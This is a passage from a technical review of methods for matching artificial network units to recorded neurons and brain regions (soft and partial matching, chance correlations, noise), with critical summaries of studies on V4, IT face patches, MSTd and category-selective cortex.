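Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended one-to-one assignment to populations of different sizes by letting a unit divide its weight among several neurons. The method is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from warehouses to customers at the lowest cost. With n units and m neurons, each unit has 1/n of weight to send out and each neuron must receive exactly 1/m. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight sent from unit i to neuron j, the score is

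s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where no weight is negative, each unit's weights add up to 1/n, and each neuron's add up to 1/m. When n and m are equal, the best plan normally doesn't split any weight, and the score is the same as for one-to-one assignment.

Khosla and Williams illustrate why the totals matter with three small networks. X has three units, Y has three different ones, and Z contains copies of all six. No two different units overlap in their responses, so the similarity between units is 1 for a copy and 0 otherwise. (In this example they use tuning curves scaled to the same length, without subtracting the mean.)

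Semi-matching gives X and Y a score of 0 with each other, but X and Y each match Z perfectly because Z contains a copy of every unit in both. Someone who saw only the two perfect scores might conclude that X and Y are alike. One-to-one assignment has the same problem if it allows unmatched units in the larger network, because X then matches Z perfectly with three of Z's units left over.

In soft matching, each unit of X has a weight of 1/3 to distribute, but each unit of Z can receive only 1/6. Each unit of X therefore sends half of its weight to its copy, and the other half has to go to units copied from Y, which contribute nothing. The total is 3 × (1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0) = 0.5.

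| Procedure | X with Y | X with Z | Y with Z | Z with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One-to-one with spare units allowed | 0 | 1 | 1 | not defined |
| Soft matching | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Semi-matching from the larger network to the smaller also reveals the difference (last column), because only three of Z's six units have a copy in X. Soft matching gives the same score in both directions. Its distance version, the square root of the average squared difference between tuning curves, also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Y can't exceed the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. Here those distances are about 1.41, 1 and 1.

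The better score for X and Z depends on the question. It is 1 if a researcher wants to know whether every neuron has a counterpart somewhere in a network, which is true for X, and 0.5 if the question is whether two populations consist of the same kinds of units in the same proportions.

Soft matching has had mixed results in practice. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* tested it on networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Soft matching predicted a layer in one network from the same layer in another less well than ridge regression did. It was also worse at telling layers apart, because it gave fairly low similarity scores even to the same layer in two networks. Wu and colleagues found that it separated families of vision models by 3.59 standard deviations, not far behind RSA and better than linear prediction. The two studies used different tasks,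 which may explain the different results. A design may affect the tuning of many units in a recognisable way even if two networks of that design don't learn the same units, and soft matching could then identify the family but not the layer. Scores may also be low because units mix features differently, a possibility that Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) examine in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*.

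### Leaving some units unmatched

Soft matching has to assign all the weight, including that of broken recording channels and units with no counterpart. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) removes this requirement. Each unit may send *at most* 1/n and each neuron may receive *at most* 1/m, and the procedure finds the best plan whose total weight is a chosen fraction s between 0 and 1. In the three-network example, s = 0.5 would let every unit of X send weight only to its copy in Z, and the average correlation of the matched weight would be 1.

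The difficulty is choosing s. The average correlation tends to rise as s falls, because the procedure drops the worst pairs first, so readers need to know s to interpret a score. Kapoor and colleagues try a range of fractions, plot the cost of the matching against the fraction left out, and choose the point where the curve bends most sharply. They warn that this method fails when the curve has no sharp bend.

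In a test of partial matching on simulated populations, the reference population had 100 units. Model A contained a counterpart for all 100 plus 60 units of pure noise, while Model B had 100 units, of which 80 matched. Ordinary soft matching scored Model B higher, at 0.415 against 0.339 for Model A. Partial matching scored Model A higher, at 0.715 against 0.645 for Model B. Ranking Model A higher is correct if the extra 60 units are noise. If they represented something the reference population lacked, a lower score for Model A would be reasonable, and the correlations alone can't distinguish these two cases.

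On fMRI data, partial matching tended to discard voxels with unreliable responses, even though it had no information about which voxels were unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues also pooled voxels from two visual regions, matched them between two people, and counted how often a voxel's partner came from the corresponding region. For one pair of regions, partial matching raised this share from 83 to 97 per cent but kept only 42 per cent of the voxels. Removing voxels with a noise ceiling below 0.3 and then using ordinary soft matching did better than partial matching in 8 of the 15 pairs of regions. Partial matching is therefore most useful when there are no repeated measurements to identify unreliable voxels, or when reliable units may lack a counterpart.

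### The best of 10,000 chance correlations

Any procedure that searches for good partners will find some by luck. Take one neuron, 100 stimuli and 10,000 units that have nothing to do with the neuron. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the distribution of a single chance correlation. If the responses are independent and follow bell curves, r² has a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, where n is the number of stimuli. With 100 stimuli, a chance correlation is typically about 0.1 in size, and it exceeds 0.387 in either direction only about once in 14,400 tries. But there are 10,000 tries, and

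(1 − 1/14,400)^10,000 ≈ 0.5

so the best chance correlation is above 0.387 half of the time. In other words, an experimenter should expect a best "match" of about 0.39, or 0.37 if only positive correlations count, from a network that shares nothing with the neuron.

Adding stimuli lowers the best chance correlation much more than removing units does. By the same calculation, it falls to about 0.13 with 1,000 stimuli and rises to about 0.53 with 50, while going from 10,000 units to 100,000 raises it only from 0.39 to 0.43. Real units are not independent, which should lower these numbers because similar units amount to fewer separate tries, but the effect may be small. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated 1,000 candidates and found that making half of them strongly correlated with one another did not change the results much.

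Held-out stimuli remove this bias, because an unrelated unit that reached 0.39 by luck has an expected correlation of zero on new stimuli. This works only if the held-out stimuli play no part in choosing the match. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* demonstrates the problem with 160 simulated samples in two classes, each sample described by 20,000 random features. A classifier appeared to be 91 per cent accurate when the simulation used all the samples to select the most promising features, but 45 to 56 per cent accurate, about chance, when it used only the training samples.

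The training and test stimuli also have to be separate in content. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched language model units to voxels in the brains of people reading sentences, many of which came from the same short passages. They held out whole passages so that sentences from the same passage, which share a topic, would not appear in both sets.

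Held-out data prevent false matches but do not recover missed ones. Suppose one unit truly correlates with the neuron at 0.3 and the other 9,999 are unrelated to it. With 100 stimuli, one of the unrelated units will usually show the highest correlation and be selected, but its correlation on the held-out set will be about zero. The experimenter will correctly reject that unit but miss the one that truly correlates with the neuron.

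### Noise in the neuron

The same missed match can occur when a unit has exactly the neuron's tuning but the neuron's responses vary from trial to trial. The expected correlation is then

observed r = true r × √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the neuron. If the reliability for single presentations is 0.15, a perfect partner reaches only 0.39, which is no better than the best of 10,000 unrelated units on 100 stimuli. Averaging ten presentations of each stimulus raises the reliability to 0.64 and the expected correlation to 0.80.

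The experimenter could instead use the 1,000 presentations to show 1,000 different stimuli once each. The perfect partner's correlation would still be only 0.39, but the highest correlation arising by chance would drop to 0.13, so the perfect partner would stand out about as clearly as with the repeats. The experimenter would still need some repeats to measure reliability.

The noise correction used for encoding models can't correct a wrong match, and it would inflate a chance correlation as much as a real one. Researchers therefore often leave out noisy neurons or voxels before matching. De Varda and colleagues took the most language-selective tenth of each person's voxels and kept the most reliable fifth of those.

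### Neurons, copies and stimuli

Matches also depend on which neurons the experimenter records. Imagine a brain area with 1,000 neurons that correspond exactly to a layer's 1,000 units, each unrelated to all the others. An experimenter records 100 of the neurons. Semi-matching from neurons to units gives a perfect score. Soft matching gives 0.1, but only because the sample is so small that each neuron must receive the weight of ten units, only one of which resembles it. Partial matching with s = 0.1 would find all 100 pairs.

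Small samples also lower the similarity between two animals, so a fair comparison needs similar numbers of neurons on both sides. Feather and colleagues recommend measuring how consistency between animals changes with the number of neurons, stimuli and repeats. They cite an extrapolation from mouse visual cortex in which consistency approached 1 as the number of neurons grew, faster for electrode recordings than for calcium imaging.

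In a convolutional network, a unit can mean either a single output or a whole channel, which is all the outputs of one filter. The first layer in Li and colleagues' networks has 96 filters, each applied at 55 × 55 positions, so it has either 290,400 units or 96. Li and colleagues count each channel as one unit and treat its output at each position in each image as a separate measurement. Dravid and colleagues do much the same, but the grids in their vision models differ in size, so they first resample the outputs to a common grid.

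Filters in two networks can be compared across all positions because both networks have an output for every position. A neuron in early visual cortex, however, typically responds to only a small part of the visual field. Searching all 3,025 copies of each filter for the best match greatly increases the number of candidates and makes chance matches more likely. Averaging over all positions instead may make a filter with the right preference look like a poor match, because the average includes edges and textures outside the neuron's part of the visual field. It is safer to locate that part with separate stimuli and compare only the copies there.

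A narrow set of stimuli can produce false matches that can't be detected with held-out data or extra repeats. If a unit responds to red things and a neuron to round things, and the experimenter shows only red balls and blue boxes, their responses will be perfectly correlated, even on new pictures of those objects. The correlation falls to zero if the experimenter adds blue balls and red boxes so that all four combinations are equally common. A narrow set can also hide a match. If the unit and the neuron both respond to roundness but every object is equally round, the neuron's responses vary only because of noise, and no unit will correlate with it.

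To look beyond the original stimuli, Kapoor and colleagues synthesised the image that drives each unit most in two image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. The images were nearly identical for pairs in the best-matched tenth of units but clearly different for pairs in the worst-matched tenth.

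## Single-unit matches in the visual cortex

Several groups have searched trained networks for units that resemble recorded neurons, mostly from the visual areas of macaque monkeys. Only some paired single units with single neurons. Others fitted the same description to units and neurons, or compared the statistics of the two populations, which is weaker evidence that any particular unit has a counterpart in the brain.

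### Curved outlines in V4

Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curve at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for similar units in AlexNet, a network trained on photographs. They used 362 simple shapes from an earlier experiment that recorded 109 V4 neurons in macaques. They tested only the central copy of each convolutional filter, which left 22,096 distinct units.

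They described the tuning of units and neurons with the same small model. For a point on the outline with curvature c, at angle a from the shape's centre, the model's response is proportional to

exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

where μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and angle, and σ_c and σ_a set how quickly the response falls away from them. One unit in AlexNet's second layer preferred a sharp point at the upper left, and its responses correlated with the model's at 0.78.

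From the second layer on, typical units fitted the model slightly better than typical V4 neurons did, but after correction for noise in the recordings, typical neurons fitted it better than typical units in any layer. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14 per cent of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none matched the highest correlations in the trained network. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses across the shapes, 99 per cent of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model does not fit just any set of numbers.

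However, V4 neurons also tend to keep their preferences when a shape moves within the part of the visual field they respond to. The second-layer unit preferred different shapes when they were shown 13 pixels to the left, although its overall response was still 87 per cent of the maximum. Only the four deepest layers typically matched the position tolerance of 39 V4 neurons from another experiment. The best unit, in the seventh of eight layers, scored 0.77 for curvature and 0.91 for tolerance. The highest V4 scores were 0.80 and 0.97, but they came from separate experiments, so it is unclear from these data whether any one neuron reaches both.

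Photographs revealed preferences that the shapes could not. Some V4-like units in the middle layers responded best to the undersides of dog paws, or to upward-pointing features such as wolf ears and steeples. In the last layer, the curvature model also fitted the unit for the category "red wolf". But for the ten most V4-like units in that layer, the best photograph produced on average more than eight times the response of the best shape. Calling such a unit a curvature detector would leave out most of what drives it. Pospisil and colleagues point out that the same could be true of V4 neurons, which might also prefer colours or textures that the original experiment never varied.

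They also matched units to neurons by finding the single unit that best predicted each neuron and testing it on held-out shapes. The best unit predicted 53 neurons better than the curvature model did, and 56 worse. The difference was significant for only 21 neurons, of which the curvature model predicted 11 better and the best unit 10. This is a good result for a network not designed to imitate V4, but the curvature model is a modest standard, with a median correlation of 0.47.

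Pospisil and colleagues did not test a weighted sum of units, so their results don't show how much it would have improved on the best single unit. No one seems to have directly repeated the curvature comparison with newer networks. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared 23 networks and found that features learned for classifying images predicted V4 best, but it combined each network's features rather than looking for single-unit matches.

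### Photographs of objects in V4 and IT

Arend, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*, ran a broader search using 14 image classifiers. They compared units with recordings from 88 electrode sites in V4 and 168 in IT, made while macaques viewed 2,560 greyscale pictures of objects from eight categories. For each site, they chose the unit in the network with the highest correlation. The median correlation in NASNet-large, one of the most accurate classifiers of the time, was 0.62 for V4 and 0.43 for IT. Networks that were better at recognising objects generally scored higher.

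Correlations this high are unlikely to be due to chance. If the pictures counted as independent samples, the best of 20 million unrelated units would reach a correlation of only about 0.11. But Arend and colleagues chose and scored the matches on the same pictures, so the published correlations are somewhat too high. They acknowledge this and note that the procedure may also favour larger networks, which have more candidate units.

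The matches are also less exclusive than the term "one-to-one" in the paper's abstract suggests. The procedure was semi-matching, which allows sites to share a partner, and two of the eight illustrated sites do. Each electrode site also picks up one to three neurons, so many of the matches may be with a small group of cells.

Arend and colleagues then tested whether the matched units could stand in for the recorded sites. They trained a linear classifier to name the object's category from the units' outputs, then replaced each output with the response of the matching IT site. The classifier was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. A linear classifier has a separate weight for each unit, so its success depends on pairing units with the right sites. However, Arend and colleagues used the same pictures throughout and had chosen each unit because it responded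 to them much as its site did, so some success was almost guaranteed.

As a further control, Arend and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a layer, and the correlations dropped noticeably. They also compared the best single units with published results for weighted sums of units. The weighted sums scored higher overall, but the best single unit did better at some sites, possibly because the search for single units covered every layer while each weighted sum used only one. The true advantage of the weighted sums is probably larger, because only their scores came from held-out pictures. The pattern held across all 14 networks, but these date from 2018 or earlier, and Arend and colleagues called their results preliminary.

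### Faces

The strongest evidence for matches with single neurons comes from a network trained without labels. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used a beta-variational autoencoder, or β-VAE. This network compresses a picture into the outputs of a few "latent" units, then rebuilds the picture from them. Training minimises

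reconstruction error + β × penalty

where the penalty encourages the latent units to vary independently. With a larger β, each unit is more likely to control a single property of the picture, such as hairstyle or age, a result known as disentanglement.

The neural data came from 159 neurons in two macaques, recorded in AM, a patch of IT that responds selectively to faces. The monkeys viewed 2,100 photographs of faces, and the network learned from mirror images of nearly the same set. One neuron's responses followed a latent unit that changed a face's apparent gender, and another's followed a unit that added or removed a smile. Not all the units were easy to name. When 300 people chose from 17 labels for each of 11 units, an average of 32 per cent picked the most popular label, compared with about 12 per cent expected by chance.

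Higgins and colleagues predicted each neuron from the latent units with lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero. Their alignment score measures how concentrated the remaining weight is on one unit, so weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 score higher than four equal weights. The β-VAE scored higher than every other model they compared, including a face-recognition network, ordinary autoencoders and a handcrafted model of faces. It aligned with the neurons about as well as small subsets of the neurons aligned with the whole recorded population.

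To check that the alignment depended on individual neurons, the researchers replaced the recorded responses with random weighted averages of them, and the alignment scores dropped sharply. They also trained 400 versions of the β-VAE and found that the more disentangled ones aligned better with the neurons, with a correlation of 0.96.

But a high alignment score shows only that the other units add little to the prediction, so the matched unit may still predict the neuron poorly. Close matches are uncommon in this patch. Only about 10 per cent of the neurons had a β-VAE unit that explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the handcrafted model together.

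In a more demanding test, Higgins and colleagues paired each of 12 latent units with one neuron and predicted the unit's output from that neuron alone. From these predictions, the β-VAE's decoder produced recognisable versions of faces that were not in the network's training data. Two ordinary autoencoders needed 27 and 30 neurons. Unlike the classifier test by Arend and colleagues, this one used different faces for choosing the pairs and for testing them, so the result is not an artefact of how the pairs were chosen.

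The photographs were all cropped frontal views without strong expressions, so a unit and a neuron that respond similarly to them might respond differently to faces in profile or to other objects. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (2024) used the same kind of network to study face processing in the human brain, but did not repeat the comparison with macaque neurons. The dimensions its network learned did not seem to include fine details, such as the size and position of the eyes, that earlier work had found in macaque face patches.

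Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, studied units and neurons that distinguish between people. They gave 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a face-recognition network and recorded responses to the same photographs from 53 electrode channels in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex. They also recorded 667 neurons in eight neurosurgery patients' medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus and amygdala. Seventy-six of these neurons responded differently to different people. Some of the network's units and some of the patients' neurons were selective for a single celebrity, and others for several.

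This similarity is weaker than a match between single units and neurons. Wang and colleagues compared the distances between responses to pairs of people, much as RSA does, and the percentages of selective neurons and units. The distances in the monkey's IT correlated with those in the network's middle and late layers, and the distances in the patients correlated most strongly with those in the output layer. The percentages often differed, and units selective for a single celebrity were more common in the later layers than such neurons were in the patients. Even equal percentages would have been hard to interpret, because noise makes a neuron less likely than a unit to pass a test for selectivity.

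Wang and colleagues found that the units' ability to distinguish identities extended to other networks, but they did not compare single units with weighted sums as predictors of a neuron. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later fitted weighted sums of network features to recordings from 14 patients viewing 500 pictures of objects. The sums predicted many channels in the ventral temporal cortex, which processes the appearance of objects, but few in the medial temporal lobe. Neurons there tended to respond to objects within a limited region of a feature space. A weighted sum keeps rising as a stimulus moves further in its preferred direction, so it is a poor description of a neuron that responds most in the middle of a range. For such neurons, a weighted sum may not be the right standard for judging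 a single unit.

### High-low frequency detectors

In these studies, researchers started with known neurons and searched for similar units. The search for high-low frequency detectors went the other way, starting with units that interpretability researchers at OpenAI described in 2020 in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Each unit responds when one side of its part of the image contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smoother (low spatial frequency). This contrast often marks the edge of an object, such as a furry animal in front of a blurred background. If brains have developed the same feature, some visual neurons should respond best to this combination of high and low frequencies.

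The mouse V1 experiment with varied images, mentioned earlier for its test of encoding models, found something similar without looking for these detectors. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, published in 2026 after a 2023 preprint, reports that many neurons divide their part of the visual field in two. The neuron responds to a texture in one part even when the texture shifts position, but in the other part it needs a specific pattern in a fixed place. Of 1,200 neurons analysed with the model, 77 per cent preferred higher frequencies in the shift-tolerant part, and about 5 per cent preferred the reverse.

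The experimenters confirmed the two-part structure in living mice. Images that combined a shifting texture with a fixed pattern produced 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31 per cent for images made entirely of shifting texture. Electrode recordings and calcium imaging gave similar measures of the structure, so the imaging method probably didn't create it.

The evidence that these neurons respond to object boundaries comes from the model alone. The experimenters took photographs of birds, replaced the birds and backgrounds with striped patterns, and ran the resulting images through the model. Nearly all the modelled neurons responded most strongly to images with a boundary. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in stripe frequency for 39 per cent, only in stripe angle for 22 per cent, and in both for 38 per cent, so frequency is not the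 only difference that excites these cells.

The description of the InceptionV1 detectors specifies only a frequency range on each side, but the mouse neurons also need a particular pattern in the smoother part. When the experimenters tested a version of their model with shift-tolerant textures on both sides, which is closer to the description of the detectors, its images drove the neurons' responses less well.

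The finding supports the general idea that brains and networks both use changes in spatial frequency to find boundaries. It does not establish a one-to-one match, which would require showing the same images to InceptionV1 and the mice and correlating the responses of units and neurons. Those correlations are also needed to tell how much better a weighted sum of InceptionV1's units would match the neurons' responses than its best single detector would.

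### Optic flow in MSTd

Optic flow is the pattern of motion across the visual field when an observer moves. Neurons in macaque MSTd, an area that processes motion, respond to particular directions of travel and to rotations of the eyes or head. In *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, Layton and Steinmetz (2024) trained networks to estimate both kinds of movement from simulated optic flow. They then compared the distributions of the units' preferences with published results for MSTd neurons, including 307 tested with directions of travel and 127 tested with rotations. They did not pair individual units with neurons.

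Layton and Steinmetz's standard convolutional network estimated the direction of travel accurately, with an average error of 5.5 degrees. But many of its units had several peaks in their tuning for rotation, so they responded strongly to rotations about quite different axes. The recorded neurons typically had a single peak. When Layton and Steinmetz required most of the network's weights to be zero or positive, its units also tended to have single peaks, but the network became much less accurate. The multiple peaks may come from negative weights. If a unit subtracts a narrowly tuned input from a broadly tuned one, its response can dip in the middle and leave a peak on each side. But Layton and Steinmetz judged the number of peaks largely from example units and did not report how common multiple peaks were.

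The model that best resembled MSTd overall was non-negative matrix factorisation, which does not learn to estimate movement at all. It starts with a table A of responses from 9,000 simulated neurons in MT, an area that sends signals to MSTd, and approximates it as

A ≈ HW

where no entry in any of the tables is negative. Each row of W is a pattern of MT activity, and H gives the amount of each pattern needed to rebuild the response to each stimulus. Layton and Steinmetz treated the values in H as the activity of 896 model MSTd neurons.

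The ranking of the models changes with the property they are compared on. One published measure is the share of neurons whose preferred direction of travel lies within 30 degrees of each main axis:

| | Left or right | Forward or backward | Up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded MSTd neurons | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13% | 8% | 25% |
| Network with non-negative weights | 42% | 3% | 36% |
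| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 7% | 0.4% | 44% |

The standard network is clearly the closest on this measure, although its units have an unrealistic preference for backward movement that the table does not show. Non-negative weights therefore did not improve every property, although they brought the shape of the rotation tuning closer to that of the neurons. They also left 53 per cent of the units silent for every test stimulus, compared with 7 per cent in the standard network.

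The cortex contains many inhibitory connections, so a ban on negative weights does not realistically describe its wiring. The ban may instead be a crude way of encouraging units to represent separate parts of the input. Layton and Steinmetz tested only fairly small networks, and they did not fit weighted sums of units to recorded neurons. The standard network contained accurate information about movement, so weighted sums of its units might predict MSTd neurons well even though many individual units have the wrong tuning.

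Matrix factorisation and the β-VAE both learn to reconstruct their input under a constraint on how they divide it up, rather than to perform a task. Reconstruction alone is probably not enough to produce close single-unit matches, since ordinary autoencoders aligned less well with face neurons than the β-VAE did. The evidence is thin, with only two models and two brain areas, but it suggests that the constraint on the units may matter more for single-unit matches than task accuracy does.

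## Units and brain regions that share a name

Researchers often name a unit after a neuron or brain region that responds most strongly to the same kind of input. A "face unit" responds more to faces than to other pictures, and so does the fusiform face area (FFA), a region on the underside of the human brain. But units with very different tuning can get the same name. A unit that outputs 10 for faces and 0 for everything else is a face unit, but a lenient test would also count one that outputs 10 for faces and 9 for everything else.

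### Face, body and scene units

To find the FFA in a person, experimenters use a *localizer*, a set of pictures from several categories, and select the voxels that respond more to faces than to the other categories. They use the same method to find the extrastriate body area (EBA) and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds most to scenes. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, applied this procedure to 35 trained networks. They counted a unit as face-selective only if it responded more to faces than to each of the other categories separately, with a t value above 7. The t value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Trained networks of every design they tried contained face, body and scene units, and these units showed the same selectivity on a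 second set of pictures.

Dipani and Ratan Murty then compared responses to individual photographs, using fMRI recordings from eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs three times. For each person and region, they averaged the responses of the selective voxels to each photograph, then correlated the 515 averages with those of the other seven people. After correction for noise, the median correlation was 0.98 for the FFA, 0.99 for the EBA and 1.01 for the PPA. (A corrected correlation can exceed 1 if the estimate of the recordings' reliability is too low.) The average tuning of these regions is therefore almost identical from person to person.

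The networks did much worse, even though Dipani and Ratan Murty used other photographs to choose the best-matching layer for each region. The best network was a version of SigLIP2, which learns to match pictures with text. The average response of its selective units correlated with the brain at roughly 0.7, which was lower than the agreement between people by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes. In many cases, a human region with a different preference resembled the target region more than a network's units did. For example, the body area could match the FFA better than a network's face units did.

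The gap was wider when Dipani and Ratan Murty measured multivariate structure with representational similarity analysis (RSA). People again agreed almost perfectly, but the best network fell short by 0.43 for faces, 0.62 for bodies and 0.75 for scenes.

The localizer may have picked the wrong units, but the gap remained when the researchers chose units in other ways. They used a second localizer, made from frames of colour videos, which picked out largely different units in the same networks. They also varied the threshold for t from 3 to 11. Finally, they ignored the labels and used semi-matching to choose a unit for each voxel on a separate set of 485 photographs. The typical gap was still 0.22 to 0.26 in average tuning and 0.50 to 0.68 in multivariate structure.

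Dipani and Ratan Murty looked for differences between units and brain regions in one person and one network, then tested them on new photographs, the other seven people and ten other networks. Responses to human and animal faces differed more in face units than in the corresponding brain region. Whether limbs were visible affected body units more than the EBA. The PPA responded much less to scenes with people in them, and scene units only slightly less.

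Removing the selective units from a layer also hardly changed an encoding model's predictions of the regions' responses, while using only those units made the predictions substantially worse. The first result is weaker evidence against a match than it may seem, because if the remaining units carry the same information in other mixtures, a weighted sum of them can replace even a unit with exactly the right tuning. The second result is partly expected, because the regression has fewer predictors. Both results suggest that the information needed to predict these regions is spread widely across the layer.

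### The case that selective units explain the regions

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion using the same fMRI dataset, main localizer and 515 test photographs. Their main network was an AlexNet trained without labels to give similar outputs to altered versions of the same picture. It developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and silencing each group impaired recognition of different objects.

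They predicted each voxel in 11 regions using only units with the matching preference. They required the weights to be positive and used a penalty that pushed most of them towards zero. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.58 for FFA-1 (either the front or back part of the FFA), 0.69 for the PPA, 0.48 for the EBA and 0.28 for a region selective for written words. The face units predicted FFA-1 much better than the features of a network trained only to recognise people's faces, which reached 0.32. Selective units from an untrained network also did worse.

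The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Prince and colleagues fitted weights to each person's voxels, so their model could ignore face units that the FFA doesn't resemble. Dipani and Ratan Murty averaged the units without fitting weights. The papers also used different standards, so a correlation of 0.58 can meet Prince and colleagues' standard but not Dipani and Ratan Murty's. Prince and colleagues asked whether selective units predict a region better than rival sets of features do, while Dipani and Ratan Murty asked whether the units match the region as well as another person's brain does.

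Restricting the weights to positive values was important because, when Prince and colleagues used ordinary regression instead, units whose preference didn't match a region's also predicted it reasonably well. For example, scene units can predict a face region with negative weights, because the two often respond in opposite ways.

Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found closer agreement without fitting any weights. They tested eight networks trained without labels and 32 people on 40 types of picture, including round and angular objects, animals, and objects in which people see illusory faces. Across the 40 types, the average response of the face units correlated with that of the FFA at 0.73, and the scene units correlated with the PPA at 0.93. The correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83 without pictures of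 the preferred category, so the match did not come only from separating that category from the rest. Face units and the FFA also preferred round objects and textures, while scene units and the PPA preferred angular ones.

These scores are high partly because Janini and Cichy compared averages over many pictures. Their 5,152 pictures come to about 130 per type. Suppose half of the variance in a unit's responses depends on the type of picture and the other half on the individual picture, and the same is true of a brain region. If the two agree completely about types but not at all about individual pictures, their correlation across single pictures is 0.5. After averaging 130 pictures of each type, it is

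1 / (1 + 1/130) ≈ 0.99

Both sets of results can therefore be correct. Selective units seem to share many of a region's broad preferences but differ from it in much of their response to particular pictures. When someone interprets a unit, a description that holds for category averages can fail for an individual photograph.

### What an average over a voxel can hide

All of these comparisons concern voxels rather than single neurons. If a voxel's average response is 6 to faces and 2 to objects, every neuron in it might respond that way. Alternatively, 60 per cent of the neurons might respond with 10 to faces and 0 to objects, 20 per cent with 10 to objects and 0 to faces, and the rest to neither. A unit that responded only to faces would have many close matches in the second case and none in the first.

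Even the most selective voxels carry information about more than their preferred category. van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, used non-negative matrix factorisation to break down the responses of the FFA, EBA and PPA in four people. They found between 8 and 20 patterns per area that were consistent across people. Most related to the area's preferred category, but some did not. This shows that several kinds of tuning are mixed within a voxel, but not whether they are mixed within single neurons or belong to different neighbouring neurons.

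A mismatch with voxels is similarly limited as evidence about neurons. The low scores in Dipani and Ratan Murty's comparison show that the averages of the two populations differ, but some units could still closely match some neurons, because the brain region may contain many other neurons that change the average. A perfect match between averages would not prove that any unit resembles a neuron either. Only recordings from single cells can show whether one does, and the macaque face-patch recordings described earlier showed a few close matches.

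The name of a brain region can also imply more specialization than its voxels show. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from scratch to predict voxel responses, without labels for what the pictures contained. The network for the FFA developed units that detected heads, and the one for the word area developed units that detected signboards. Most of the selectivity remained when Khosla and Wehbe removed all pictures containing the preferred category from training. The voxels may therefore respond to general visual patterns that are common in faces or words but also occur elsewhere. If so, "face area" is a useful summary of what drives the region most but doesn't fully describe what it computes.

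### Selectivity before training

If networks with random weights also contain face units, the label tells us little about what a network has learned. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found such units in AlexNet before any training. They showed greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object to versions of the network with random weights, then looked for units that responded more to faces (p < 0.001). On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer passed, far more than the 22 or so expected by chance.

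The units responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones, and responded strongly to four new sets of faces. Their average selectivity did not differ significantly from that of 158 neurons in monkey IT, but the spread of values did. Images designed to excite the units looked roughly like faces. Baek and colleagues suggest that random wiring may give an infant's brain a primitive selectivity that experience later refines.

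The same approach finds units selective for many other objects. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports such units for monitors, beds and chairs, among others, in randomly initialized versions of AlexNet. This makes it less likely that faces are special in these networks.

Several later studies found evidence against robust selectivity in untrained networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 20 untrained networks, using four designs with five sets of random weights each. None had units selective for all three categories at their usual threshold of t above 7. Some units passed a lower threshold of t above 3, but their preferences were not consistent on new pictures. Prince and colleagues found that 14.6 per cent of the units in one layer of an untrained AlexNet were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7 per cent after training. The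 untrained network's preferences were also weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures. Janini and Cichy got the same result with an untrained ResNet-50, a deeper network.

The disagreement is probably more about the test than about the networks. Baek and colleagues' new pictures were all faces, while the later studies also used new pictures of the other categories. A unit in a random network might pass Baek and colleagues' test because it responds weakly to something in the original pictures of objects, such as their typical outlines, and then fail when those pictures change. The later studies are more convincing on whether a unit should be called a "face unit", because they vary both the faces and the other categories. Their results are still compatible with a weak bias towards faces in random networks, which is all that Baek and colleagues' developmental hypothesis requires.

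### Number units

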